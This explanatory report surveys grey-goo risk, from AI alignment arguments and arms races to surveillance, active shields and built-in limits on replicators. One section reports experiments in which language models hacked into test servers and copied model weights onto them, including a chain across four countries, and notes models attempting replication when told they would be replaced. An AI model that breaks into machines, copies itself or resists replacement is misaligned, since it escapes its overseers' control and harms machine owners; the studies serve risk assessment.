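### Whether grey goo would need an AI

The story of the missing "k" is part of a larger argument that grey goo would need a powerful AI. Most mutant machines would be stupid, and a person could pick one up and scrap it. To defeat people who fought back, the machines would have to find new materials, redesign themselves when an element ran short, and outwit their opponents. Evolution might eventually make them intelligent enough to do this, as it did with humans. On this view, the danger comes from the machines' decision-making, so whatever keeps an AI aligned with human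 interests would also keep replicators safe.

Critics have offered two kinds of counterexample. The first is a very simple organism that needs only carbon dioxide and water, which are so abundant that it would not have to make difficult choices about where to find them. Someone might produce it by modifying a common bacterium. If it grew like mould on every surface and used up the carbon dioxide in the air, people could seal themselves indoors, but the planet would still freeze. The second is an ordinary epidemic, in which a virus can do great harm without making any decisions.

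The second counterexample is a machine the size of an ant, designed by someone malicious. It copies itself in an hour from wood, plastic, grass or flesh, and it has a poisonous bite. It is programmed to breed in dark corners and to send a few machines elsewhere as soon as there are enough. Occasionally it builds a small drone that scatters more of the machines over a distance. It could do all of this by following fixed rules, just as a computer virus only repeats the method its programmer worked out for getting into other people's computers.

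Defenders of the argument accept that such machines could be catastrophic but doubt that they could kill everyone. They say a society that was defending even part of its resources would survive unless the replicators could outsmart it. The critics answer that fast replicators might kill almost everyone within a few days of the first sign of trouble, which is too little time to invent a defence. A few days seems too short for replicators that start in one place, since Freitas thought nanoscale ones would need about a month to cross the globe on the wind. That timeline is more plausible if someone releases them at many sites.

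The concession matters more than the dispute about extinction, because if unintelligent replicators can cause a catastrophe, aligning AI doesn't remove the hazard. The carbon dioxide organism has no goals to align, and the ant does exactly what its designer wants. Even for the missing "k", error checking would help more than better values.

The argument is stronger for macroscopic replicators. A robot that has to find ore, smelt it, make its own motors and avoid being scrapped needs a lot of judgement, and people can spot it early. An AI that refused to multiply without permission would be a real safeguard in such a robot, as long as nobody could replace it with one that didn't refuse.

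### Misuse

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought grey goo would have no commercial value, essentially no military value and only limited value to terrorists. But a blackmailer might want it, because cleaning up a single outbreak would be expensive and might mean tearing up the whole area. The Center was especially worried about replicators that lived in the air or the sea.

The Center also worried about irresponsible hobbyists. People write and release many computer viruses even when they gain nothing by it, and the Center expected self-replicating machines to tempt the same sort of person. It doubted that the world could tolerate a community of amateurs releasing modified versions of grey goo.

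Freitas and Merkle cite the journalist Clive Thompson, who found in 2004 that the best computer virus writers often published their code but didn't release the viruses. Some sent a copy to antivirus companies first. The people who released viruses were often teenagers or students who had downloaded them and barely understood how they worked. An Austrian programmer showed Thompson a free program that let the user enter a name and choose from a few kinds of damage, then produced a finished three-kilobyte virus.

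An expert team might need many years to build the first dangerous replicator. After that, a hobbyist might need only a copy of the design and a machine able to build it, so someone willing to release a replicator might not need the skill to design one.

The nanofactory is the main weakness of the comparison with Thompson's virus. Almost any computer could run the virus, but nobody has a nanofactory, and the makers of one could restrict what it builds. On the other hand, people can usually repair the damage from a computer virus by restoring a backup, but they can't restore a forest that way.

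### Military competition

States are a harder problem than hobbyists because they have money, secrecy and a reason to build replicators. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler worried that states might use replicators as instruments of power. In a 2004 paper that Freitas and Merkle quote, he and Chris Phoenix said that free-living replicators would be difficult to build and that there would be little incentive to build them. They thought weapons would be easier to build and would attract more investment, so people should treat the danger mainly as a matter of military competition and arms control.

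In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper from the late 1990s, Mark Gubrud described what an arms race involving self-replicating machines might look like. He dismissed the more lurid weapons, such as a self-replicating germ that killed people with particular DNA. It would endanger its makers, would probably be easy to defend against, and would be useless against an enemy whose forces didn't depend on people. He was concerned instead about factories that copy themselves and then make large numbers of ordinary weapons. People would direct these factories, so each government might keep control of its own and still be unable to control the arms race.

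Gubrud argued that self-replicating production would make both arms races and crises unstable between countries of roughly equal strength. He took these ideas from Cold War strategy, in which an arms race is unstable if building faster than a rival brings a significant advantage, and a crisis is unstable if moving first brings one.

Gubrud based his reasoning about the arms race on how quickly replicators could double. He assumed that nanoscale replicators would copy themselves in perhaps 15 minutes, and that a build-up might reach the limits of available energy and materials within a day. A country would fall behind by roughly a factor of two for each generation it missed, so one that began an hour late would miss four generations and be outnumbered 16 to one. Gubrud thought an advantage of only a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. This would tempt a weaker country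 to start early and in secret, and a stronger one to attack before its rival caught up.

The crisis would also get worse as the forces grew. Weapons from both sides would be mixed together in the oceans and in orbit, so adding more would put each one closer to its nearest enemy and shorten the time an attack would take. An attacker that struck everywhere at once could destroy many of its enemy's weapons before the enemy could respond.

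Much of this depends on the 15-minute doubling time. If automated industry doubles once a year, as Binder and Forethought estimate, a country that starts a month late is only about 6% behind. Inspectors and diplomats would have time to react, although a delay of several years would still be dangerous. Nuclear weapons could also deter an attack. Gubrud expected them to do so for a long time, but he thought mass-produced shelters and interceptors might eventually weaken this deterrent.

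He didn't think the problem required nanotechnology, because AI that could replace people throughout industry and the armed forces would create much the same problem. He pointed out that a fully automated production system is by definition potentially self-replicating, though it would take longer to copy itself using ordinary machines.

Gubrud argued that people, more than materials or technology, set the scale of production and war today. They get tired and go home, make mistakes, and resist being sent to fight in senseless wars. A government with an automated war machine could order it into action without delay or resistance.

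Human labour is in effect a "vitamin part" of every factory today, an input the factory needs but cannot make for itself. Workers can strike, refuse an order or tell outsiders what they are making, and someone has to train and pay them before output can grow. Once machines do all the work, the remaining limits are energy, materials and the judgement of whoever gives the orders. Gubrud also expected that countries would trade less because they could make most things from local materials, and would therefore lose one reason to keep the peace.

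He thought mutual inspections could slow the race. The most threatening part of the race would be the quantity of weapons, so countries could let one another's inspectors confirm that nobody was producing weapons in such quantities or preparing the facilities to do so. He thought countries would agree to this much more easily before a confrontation than during one. Inspections are less reassuring for nanoscale production than for ordinary factories, because the whole build-up might happen between two inspections.

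### AI software that copies itself

No robot yet copies itself from raw materials, but AI software can already copy itself in tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines this self-copying as an AI agent putting a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it processes information), the program around them, and the software both need to run.

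Researchers began by testing the steps of self-replication separately. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues divided the task into getting resources, copying out the model's weights, installing them on another computer and persisting there. They found that five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication but could do many of the steps. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested thirty models on the whole task, but gave them access to the destination computer.

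In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the models had to break into the target before copying themselves onto it. The table shows how often each model got a working copy running there, excluding runs in which it refused to try.

| Model | Released | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
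| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download. Their scores therefore measure how well they can copy another AI, not themselves. One of the smaller Qwen models did copy itself, in 33% of runs.

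The same small model also copied itself in a chain. Air and colleagues gave it a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help.

These targets were easy because each had one simple, deliberate flaw and no defences. The researchers also gave the model the target's address, though it had to find the flaw itself. The larger Qwen model has about 119 gigabytes of weights and needs a server with powerful graphics chips, which few machines on the internet have. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to soft jelly and thought moving so much data would give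 an intruder away. An expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to feasibly replicate itself at present.

Smaller models would avoid some of these problems. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports Anthropic's tests on cheap household devices. The company split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran slowly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). In a separate test on eight simulated devices, a larger model, GLM-5.2, spread to all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed many of the steps but couldn't complete the whole sequence. Anthropic expects small models to match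 GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 and thinks a self-replicating population might double every few days.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed" because Anthropic had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. His criticism is fair for the break-ins. But the television boxes still undermine the assumption that self-copying AI would always need a data centre, and most of the reassurance about size depends on that assumption. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*, Anthropic itself accepts that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today.

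A model that can copy itself won't necessarily try to. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no spontaneous attempts. Other researchers have provoked attempts by telling a model that someone was about to replace it. For now, the more likely cause of replication is a person who misuses the software by telling it to spread.

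Software copies differ from physical ones in that they take over computers people have already made instead of building their own hardware. Their population therefore can't outgrow the supply of suitable machines, and they can't turn raw materials such as trees into more copies. In the terms used for robots, their closure is very low. But they can spread faster and farther than physical replicators, because they can cross an ocean in the time it takes to send a file.

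Copies of software can also be perfect. Hintze points out that a model that copies its weight file exactly doesn't evolve, whereas a physical replicator will always make some badly formed parts. But software can improve even without copying errors. When small models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a new copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

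The copies are easier to remove in one way, because every infected computer has an owner who can disconnect it, wipe it or repair the flaw that let the software in. But it is hard to find them all. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an AI-driven worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) in an isolated network. Single attacks often failed, but the surviving copies kept attacking until one attack succeeded, and there was no central machine to shut down. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), even if only a few people had received a dangerous model, it would be extremely hard to verify that none of them had made further copies. A forgotten file can restart the population years later because it needs no food or sunlight to last.

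## Watching for illicit replicators and destroying them

An illicit replicator is easiest to stop while its makers are still working on it, because there is only one machine and someone knows where it is. Catching it at this stage requires watching people and what they buy. After a release, defenders have to watch the land, sea and air and find every copy.

### What gives replicators away

Heat is the hardest sign to hide, since no machine can build a copy of itself without giving off waste heat. Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* recommended that satellites scan the Earth's whole surface in infrared for new hot spots and changes in the amount of living matter. Satellites already watch for fires this way, and NASA's MODIS instruments routinely detect fires of about 1,000 square metres. But these satellites would miss the first macroscopic replicators. One of Feynman's Autofacs gives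 off 3 kW, about as much as an electric kettle, and a thousand of them in one place would look from orbit like any small factory.

Freitas thought thermometers could detect nanoscale replicators on the seabed once they had warmed the bottom water by one degree relative to the water 100 metres above it. In still water, that change corresponds to a heat flow of 0.005 watts per square metre, or about 2 TW over the whole seabed. From this he estimated that a population of 20,000 tonnes would be detectable.

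The calculation looks optimistic. By his own figure, the Earth's interior already releases about 0.05 watts of heat per square metre, ten times the signal he wanted to detect. In still water, that heat would make the bottom ten degrees warmer than the water 100 metres up. The real sea has no such temperature difference, because currents mix the water and carry the heat away. Thermometers would probably show nothing unusual until the population was many times larger.

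Even if the true threshold is a thousand times higher, replicators that copy themselves in 1,000 seconds reach it only about two hours later. For the same reason, better sensors add little warning time against fast replicators. Detecting a 1% dimming of the Sun would give 3.5 hours' warning before grey dust blocked it completely. Freitas suggested that an improved version of the dust monitors used in chip factories might detect the dust at a hundred-millionth of its final mass. This millionfold gain in sensitivity would add only ten and a half hours at the growth rate he assumed, but almost two years against machines that double every five weeks.

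Freitas also wanted a census, in which tiny machines sample soil, air and water and look for replicators directly. These machines would have to examine a great many harmless things. A litre of seawater contains roughly a billion bacteria and 30 billion viruses, and a cubic metre of quiet country air contains about 20 million dust particles. If the test mistook one bacterium in a million for a replicator, every litre of seawater would produce about a thousand false alarms.

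The samplers could start where the material replicators can consume is most abundant. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from a simple replicator that consumes a single uniform material, and *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* gives road asphalt and tyre rubber as the classic example. Such a machine wouldn't need the chemistry to digest every kind of living thing, and traffic would carry it from road to road.

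### Watching everyone

All these sensors work only after replicators have been released. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known case for catching the builders before then, and doing this fully would mean watching everyone.

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is an invention that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely while the world stays roughly as it is now, with police who can't prevent every crime, no effective authority above states, and people with every kind of motive. His "vulnerable world" hypothesis is that the urn contains a black ball. A free-living replicator that anyone could build from common materials would be a clear example of one.

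He finds most of the gentler remedies inadequate. Threats of punishment don't deter everyone, and he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. That is more than 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. Changing some of their minds may not reduce the risk much, because one willing person may be enough. He suggests that halving their number might reduce it by only 5 or 10%. Secrecy doesn't help if someone else makes the same discovery, and materials can't be controlled if they are everywhere. The remaining option is to detect a person's preparations and intervene before they finish.

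Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what this might involve, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the images and sound in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer. The officer can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both people and machines monitor the officers for abuse.

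He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an illustration rather than a forecast, but he thinks that at such a price the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

A system like this would take many years to build, but the warning before an attack might be only days or hours, so Bostrom considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He accepts that this would create a ready-made tool for a dictator. He suggests safeguards such as requiring several independent bodies to approve the system's use before it can operate, and showing each user only the information they need.

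Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs, and make everyone else more guarded and conventional. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay, had called the proposal a one-size-fits-all antidote. When a reader objected, its author conceded that this was sloppy, because Bostrom offers only one reason in favour of surveillance and leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

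The Panopticon has two large gaps for replicators. The tags monitor people, so they can't find machines that are already loose and replicating where nobody goes. They also don't stop a government from building replicators itself. Bostrom says that problem requires global governance strong enough to overrule states, and that better domestic surveillance might make conflict between states worse.

The proposal makes most sense once a hobbyist can make replicators at home. The expert team that builds the first one would need specialised equipment and many suppliers, so watching 8 billion people would be a very wasteful way to find them.

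### Watching suppliers and sites

Bostrom suggests that anyone trying to put his ideas into practice might start with partial measures. His examples from biotechnology include tracking key materials and equipment, requiring suppliers to check who their customers are, and vetting the staff of certain laboratories. He also wants better protection for whistleblowers. Similar rules could apply to the parts and machines that a replicator project would need.

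Nuclear weapons show that this kind of control can work when the ingredients are rare. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* points out that a bomb requires uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and reports that some experts worry more about newer technologies because they have no such bottleneck. Even nuclear monitoring can be slow. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear programme, but by then Libya had been buying from the same supply network for years.

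The vitamin parts of a macroscopic replicator are much more ordinary. A thousand Autofacs would need a tonne of starter packs, which a few vans could deliver, and would draw 3 MW, a normal load for an industrial site. A million Autofacs would need a thousand tonnes of starter packs and 3 GW, the output of about three large nuclear reactors. At Feynman's rate, the population would go from a thousand to a million in the second year. Growth that suppliers and electricity companies could easily overlook would therefore become obvious to them within roughly a year.

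Suppliers might notice an illicit replicator sooner if they looked for orders that keep doubling instead of for large orders. A customer whose orders for motor controllers and camera sensors double every five weeks is unusual even when the orders are small. A careful buyer could hide the pattern by spreading purchases among many companies, so suppliers would need to share their records, or at least send them to the same regulator.

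Supplier monitoring becomes less useful as closure rises. A replicator that makes its own motors and windmills doesn't have to buy motors or electricity. Monitoring suppliers can therefore detect the project that creates a free-living replicator, but not the replicator's descendants.

Inspectors at a site may find that permitted work looks just like forbidden work. Bill Joy wrote in Wired (2000) that verification gets harder as the two become more difficult to tell apart. Nuclear inspectors could look for radioactivity, which is easy to measure, but an automated workshop that makes metal parts for customers contains the same lathe, mill and robot as one that is making another workshop. An inspector would have to check its orders, count its machines and probably come back often. Joy expected companies to resist inspections because they would expose trade secrets. He also wanted scientists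 and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report dangerous work even at great personal sacrifice. Insiders may be the best source of warning about a small secret project, because such a project gives off little heat and buys few parts.

### How an active shield would work

Monitoring is useful only if someone can act on the findings. Police might be enough against macroscopic replicators at first, since a person with a sledgehammer can disable a 50 kg workshop. Stopping nanoscale replicators would require nanoscale defenses, such as the active shield Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation*, which people often compare to an immune system for the whole biosphere.

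Freitas worked out one such defence, against grey dust, in some detail. A million sites, about one per town, would each launch 88 kg of microscopic, non-replicating robots to a height just above the dust. Each robot would carry a piece of net with holes less than half a micrometre wide. Together the pieces would cover the Earth, and the robots would drag them down through the air at ten centimetres a second, straining the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. The robots would weigh 88,000 tonnes, compared with some 370 million tonnes of dust by the time it blocks the Sun.

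A 24-hour sweep that starts when sunlight has dimmed by 1% is too slow to prevent the darkness, but Freitas expected the defenders to catch up afterwards, when the dust grows more slowly. He also described a version that would filter the atmosphere in about 15 minutes, but it would need 10,000 times as much net, or about 44 million tonnes.

Even a perfect sweep of the air would miss the replicators carried by people and animals. By the time the replicators had dimmed sunlight by 1%, each person's lungs would hold about 10,000 of them, each bird would hold about 40, and one insect in a thousand would carry one. Freitas therefore proposed quarantining or inspecting birds and insects that passed through the net.

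Detecting replicators inside living things would require monitors inside them too. Freitas imagined 100 billion monitors in each person, with a total volume of a tenth of a cubic centimetre, checking every cell once a day. If about 40 grams of hostile replicators got into someone's body, they could drill through enough tissue to kill in one second. A milligram would need about 60 years, provided the replicators didn't multiply, so early detection would leave plenty of time for treatment. He calculated that checking every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth once a year would take 10²¹ monitors, which would fill 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 GW.

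In his view, defenders have three advantages while the attackers are still multiplying:

- They can build their machines in advance and put them where they will be needed.
- They can concentrate on fighting, while the attackers have to copy themselves and hide at the same time.
- Breaking a complicated machine usually takes less material, energy and skill than building one.

Freitas thought that only the first of these advantages remains fully effective once the attackers stop copying themselves and start destroying. A shield therefore has to find a hidden population while that population is still growing, so he considered extensive surveillance necessary.

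### How fast the defenders must work

Suppose the defenders destroy machines once in every period Δ, such as a week, and the population doubles in time T. To keep the population from growing, they must destroy at least this share of it each time:

f = 1 − 2^(−Δ/T)

With weekly clean-ups and a doubling time of five weeks, f is 1 − 2^(−1/5), or 13%. With daily clean-ups and a doubling time of one day, it is 50%.

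The share of machines that must be destroyed each week stays the same as the population grows, so the number rises. A force that can destroy r machines a week can stop a population from growing only if it has at most r·T/ln 2 machines, where T is the doubling time in weeks. The table shows this limit for a force that can destroy 10,000 machines a week.

| Doubling time | Share to destroy each week | Largest population the force can hold back | Time to reach it from one machine |
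|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3% | 750,000 | 19½ years |
| 5 weeks | 13% | 72,000 | 1½ years |
| 1 day | 99% | 2,100 | 11 days |

Past that point, the force falls further behind every week. Making the force ten times bigger delays that point by only a little over three doublings, or about 17 weeks for Autofacs and a little over three days for machines that double daily.

Holding a population steady is also much easier than eliminating it. If there are 1,000 Autofacs and the defenders destroy 20% of them every week, new copies replace most of the losses, so the population shrinks by only about 8% a week. At that rate, it takes more than a year and a half to fall to one. If the defenders destroy half each week, it takes about three months.

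Every machine has to be destroyed, because a single survivor can restart the growth. If a weekly search finds and destroys 99% of the machines, five or six searches should be enough to eliminate a billion Autofacs. But the same search fails against machines that double every day, because the surviving 1% multiply 128-fold before the next search. Real searches would do worse, since machines that survive one search are likely to be in places where the next one doesn't look either.

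Defensive machines that copy themselves could keep up with a growing population of attackers. If each side starts with one machine and doubles every five weeks, defenders who start ten weeks late have a quarter of the attackers' numbers for as long as both sides grow freely. That may be enough, because each defender would need to destroy only one attacker about every 13 days to stop the attackers' growth. If the defenders keep copying themselves meanwhile, they catch up in another ten weeks. With a doubling time of one day, the same ten-week delay would be hopeless, because the attackers would be ahead by a factor of 2⁷⁰.

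Freitas preferred defenders that don't replicate. He wrote the condition for holding attackers steady as

M_good ≥ (t_destroy/τ) · M_bad

where M_good and M_bad are the total masses of the two sides, t_destroy is the time a defender takes to find and disable one attacker, and τ is the attackers' copying time. If the attackers copy themselves in 100 seconds and a defender deals with one every ten seconds, the defenders need only a tenth of the attackers' mass. He expected t_destroy to be much shorter than τ. That is reasonable in a dense swarm, but t_destroy includes the search, which takes longer as attackers become rarer. The formula is better at showing how to stop an outbreak from growing than how to finish it off.

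Pest control involves a similar choice. Governments have long fought the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living animals, by releasing sterile flies. Because these flies can't reproduce, governments have to keep breeding and releasing more. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (2025), a policy article in *Science*, discusses using a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. If it worked, it would be cheaper and more effective than releasing sterile flies, but it still needs research and approval. Defensive machines that replicate would appeal for the same reasons, and would be just as hard to recall as a gene drive.

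### Whether a shield would be worse than the threat

Joy argued in Wired that nothing could prevent a nanotechnological shield from developing "autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere it was meant to protect. Later in 2000, in a reply to Freitas that Freitas and Merkle quote, he called such a defence "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

Joy also doubted that such a defence would work in time, and compared it to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defences might, at great expense, stop all but a few percent of missiles, but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense. Letting a few replicators through would be worse than letting a few missiles through, because the replicators would multiply.

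Freitas and Merkle answer that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. They argue that if responsible groups don't do that work, less responsible ones will still build the weapons and nobody will be able to stop them. They therefore want defenders to monitor for abuse and have their machines in position before an attack. Joy moved some way towards this view, saying by late 2003 that the technologies wouldn't stop themselves and that people should do whatever they could to "give the good guys a head start".

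Freitas prefers defenders that don't copy themselves, which addresses part of Joy's worry about autoimmunity. If such machines attack the wrong target, the damage is limited by the number that people have built. It could still be terrible, since someone could reprogram 10²¹ monitors with access to every living cell and use them as a weapon. Defenders that replicate don't have this limit, and a mistake in their instructions could cause the kind of outbreak they were built to stop.

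Some people think the risk may be unavoidable. Lewis (2009), writing about the ethics of self-replicating nanotechnology, describes a proposal for an international treaty that would let countries develop replicators safely, partly because a defence against malicious replicators might need replicators of its own.

Freitas's reply depends heavily on preparation. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate too often about generalities. In the message that Lorrey quotes, Finney also suspected that the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation that published the paper, had made a political decision to play down grey goo. That suspicion is not evidence against Freitas's calculations, but Finney's complaint about mismatched attackers and defenders is fair. A shield that checks every cell on Earth requires more advanced nanotechnology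 than a crude replicator, so the threat could easily arrive first. Preparing for macroscopic replicators is easier, because the defenders could use ordinary machines and would have months or years to build more of them.

### False alarms and the power of the watchers

A shield that acts automatically has to tell dangerous machines from harmless ones. Freitas recommended research on identification protocols like those that air forces use to avoid shooting down their own aircraft. Licensed replicators could carry a signal that stops the shield from attacking them, although an attacker would want to copy it. Natural organisms carry no such signal, so the shield would have to recognise them by their appearance or chemistry.

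When the watchers are looking for people, false alarms lead to wrongful arrests. If one person in a million is dangerous, as Bostrom guesses, a test that finds all of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag 8,000 dangerous people and 8 million innocent ones in a world of 8 billion. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but this test would flag a thousand. Investigating each alarm before making an arrest would reduce the harm, but a fast replicator might spread before the investigators finished.

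According to Lewis, Drexler worried that surveillance and immune systems would suppress terrorism so well that governments would use them against other kinds of dissent. Drexler expected terrorism to become easy to suppress as technology advanced, and thought the great struggle would be to keep governments from using the same power to suppress much more. This worry applies more to watching people than to watching the environment, because a tag worn around the neck records nearly all of someone's private life, while a satellite that looks for hot spots or a machine that samples seawater reveals very little of it.

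Sensors could also be owned by people outside government. Lewis describes a Foresight Institute project on open-source sensing, which aimed to use a decentralised network to improve security and protect the environment while preserving or even strengthening privacy and civil liberties. A network with many independent owners would be harder for one government to take over, and the owners could check one another's alarms. But an open network would also show attackers where there were no sensors, and its owners would have no authority to enter a building and destroy what they found.

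## Security chips and other limits built into the machines

Sensors and defensive machines deal with replicators that are already loose. Engineers could also build a robot that can't copy itself unless someone supplies what it lacks, such as instructions, a part or permission. The best-known list of such limits came out of a meeting in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Drexler and Merkle took part, and the Foresight Institute later published the list as guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. The participants had nanoscale machines in mind, but most of their limits would also work on a robot workshop.

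A hostile builder can leave any of these limits out. They are worth having mainly against accidents, inherited errors and thieves.

### Instructions from outside

Von Neumann's machine and living cells carry full descriptions of themselves. In a broadcast architecture, a central computer instead keeps the plans and transmits them one step at a time to many simple constructors, which carry out each step without storing it. Drexler described a nanoscale version in his textbook *Nanosystems*, with pulses of pressure as the signal. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a cell, where up to ten million ribosomes make proteins by following chemical messages from the nucleus. Constructors that don't store the plans can be smaller and simpler, and their operator can quickly switch them to a new product.

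Constructors in a broadcast system are safe because they stop when they receive no signal, so one that escapes is inert. A robot that stops only on command is dangerous whenever the command fails to reach it. The BattleBots rules for televised robot combat, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, already follow the safer principle by requiring the power for movement and weapons to cut out within one second of losing the radio signal. A broadcast constructor also contains no blueprint, so it can't pass on a damaged one, and a thief who steals it doesn't get the plans.

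Feynman's Autofac would work partly in this way, since an AI in a distant data centre runs it, but its owner might be able to install a similar AI in the shed. Sitaker (2016) points out in *Approaches to limiting self-replication* that even the small computer on a Raspberry Pi board has a gigabyte of memory. A macroscopic replicator therefore has plenty of room to store its own plans, and if its designer leaves them out, a later owner can add them.

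An attacker could also record the broadcast and play it back. Numbering and signing every message would prevent this, but would require putting some memory and computing power back into the constructors. Anyone who captured the transmitter would command every machine that receives its signal.

Blocking the signal may not stop copying completely either. In one experiment that Freitas and Merkle cite, researchers blocked a single type of message inside cells and cut production of the matching protein by 98%. If an incomplete block left robots copying at 2% of their normal rate, a population that normally doubled every five weeks would still grow, but it would take almost five years to double.

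### A missing part or fuel

Most vitamin parts have to be supplied from outside because nobody has found a practical way for the replicator to make them. A designer can also create this dependence on purpose. The Foresight Institute recommended that nanotechnology devices depend completely on a single artificial fuel, or on artificial "vitamins" that no natural environment contains.

The supply of vitamin parts limits how many machines can be built. If each copy needs one, a thief with a thousand parts can make at most a thousand machines, however fast the machines work. Fuel is a stricter limit because running out of it also stops finished machines, which can keep working without more vitamin parts.

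Biologists have tested the idea on bacteria. In 2015 a team led by Farren Isaacs at Yale reported on *E. coli* altered to need an artificial amino acid. The researchers tried to grow about 100 billion cells of their best strains without it and detected none that had escaped the dependence. But 100 billion of Freitas's smallest nanoscale replicators would weigh less than a fifth of a milligram. A test of that size can't rule out failures rare enough to go undetected but common enough to matter in a population weighing tonnes. However, machines with well-protected blueprints should mutate far less than bacteria do.

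Making robots depend on a vitamin, a part or material they can't make themselves, is a good safeguard against escape but does little to stop a capable thief. A chemist can usually reproduce what another chemist has made, and an engineer may find a substitute, much as Feynman proposed hardened steel when a critic told him he needed carbide. Owners also have reason to use fewer vitamins, since each one costs money and ties them to a supplier.

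### Blueprints, expiry dates and records

Some replicators will carry their own blueprints. The Foresight Institute wanted designers to encrypt those blueprints, so that a copying error would scramble the whole file instead of producing a mutant.

With some common ciphers, a one-bit error in the encrypted file becomes a one-bit error in the blueprint, which the designer wanted to avoid. The designer therefore has to use a cipher that makes every part of the decrypted blueprint depend on every part of the encrypted file, or add a checksum.

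Encryption also makes a stolen file less useful. Freeman Dyson, in comments that Freitas and Merkle quote, found this protection against hijacking the most interesting idea in the guidelines, and wondered whether cells had evolved something like it against viruses. But the replicator must decrypt its own blueprint, so the key is inside it. A thief with a replicator and a good laboratory may be able to extract the key, and the people who wrote the blueprint already have an unencrypted version.

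An expiry date limits how long an escape can last only if it is a fixed calendar date that every copy inherits. A limit on each machine's age would be nearly useless, because every new copy would start with the full time limit.

An expiry date helps more when the machines replicate slowly. Suppose one replicator escapes 90 days before its expiry date. If the population doubles every five weeks, there will be about six machines when the date arrives. If it doubles every day, there is time for 90 doublings, and the machines will run out of materials long before then. A machine whose clock has stopped or been set back may not expire at all.

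Plant breeders have tried to build a similar switch into seeds. Freitas and Merkle report that "terminator technology", meant to stop modified crops from breeding with related plants nearby, had only limited success. A later design in tobacco used one gene that kills seeds and another that suppresses the first. The plant breeds normally with itself, but a cross with ordinary tobacco separates the two genes, so the seeds don't grow.

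An audit trail is a record that each replicator keeps, and ideally reports, of what it has made. It doesn't prevent copying, but it lets investigators trace a stray machine to its source. The record would be most useful during a clean-up, when searchers need to know how many machines are left. A thief who plans ahead will erase it, and a machine damaged in an accident may not keep it properly.

### Machines that stay where they are

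Sitaker also suggests a limit based on size, making the smallest unit that can copy itself very large, perhaps more than a metre across. A cube one metre wide has the volume of about a quadrillion cells ten micrometres wide. If every cell-sized unit could replicate, runaway growth might start in a quadrillion places in that volume instead of one.

He also proposes leaving one step of the copying to people, such as filling the hopper with rock, carrying finished parts from one robot to another, or installing a fuse at the end. Copying would stop if people stopped doing that step. But digging up raw material is both the step most likely to damage things nearby and the one that owners most want to automate. A robot able to run a machine shop could also presumably learn to install a fuse.

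He also suggests building two types of robot, each of which can make the other type but not its own. A person who has only one type can produce any number of the other without starting exponential growth. To start that growth, a thief has to steal both types, along with the plans and materials for each.

Chris Phoenix and Drexler made the fullest case for fixed machines in their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Early designs for molecular manufacturing used microscopic machines that copied themselves, because a single one could never build anything large. A nanofactory instead fixes great numbers of small, specialised tools in place. The smallest tools build tiny blocks, and larger machines join these into bigger ones until the product is large enough to use.

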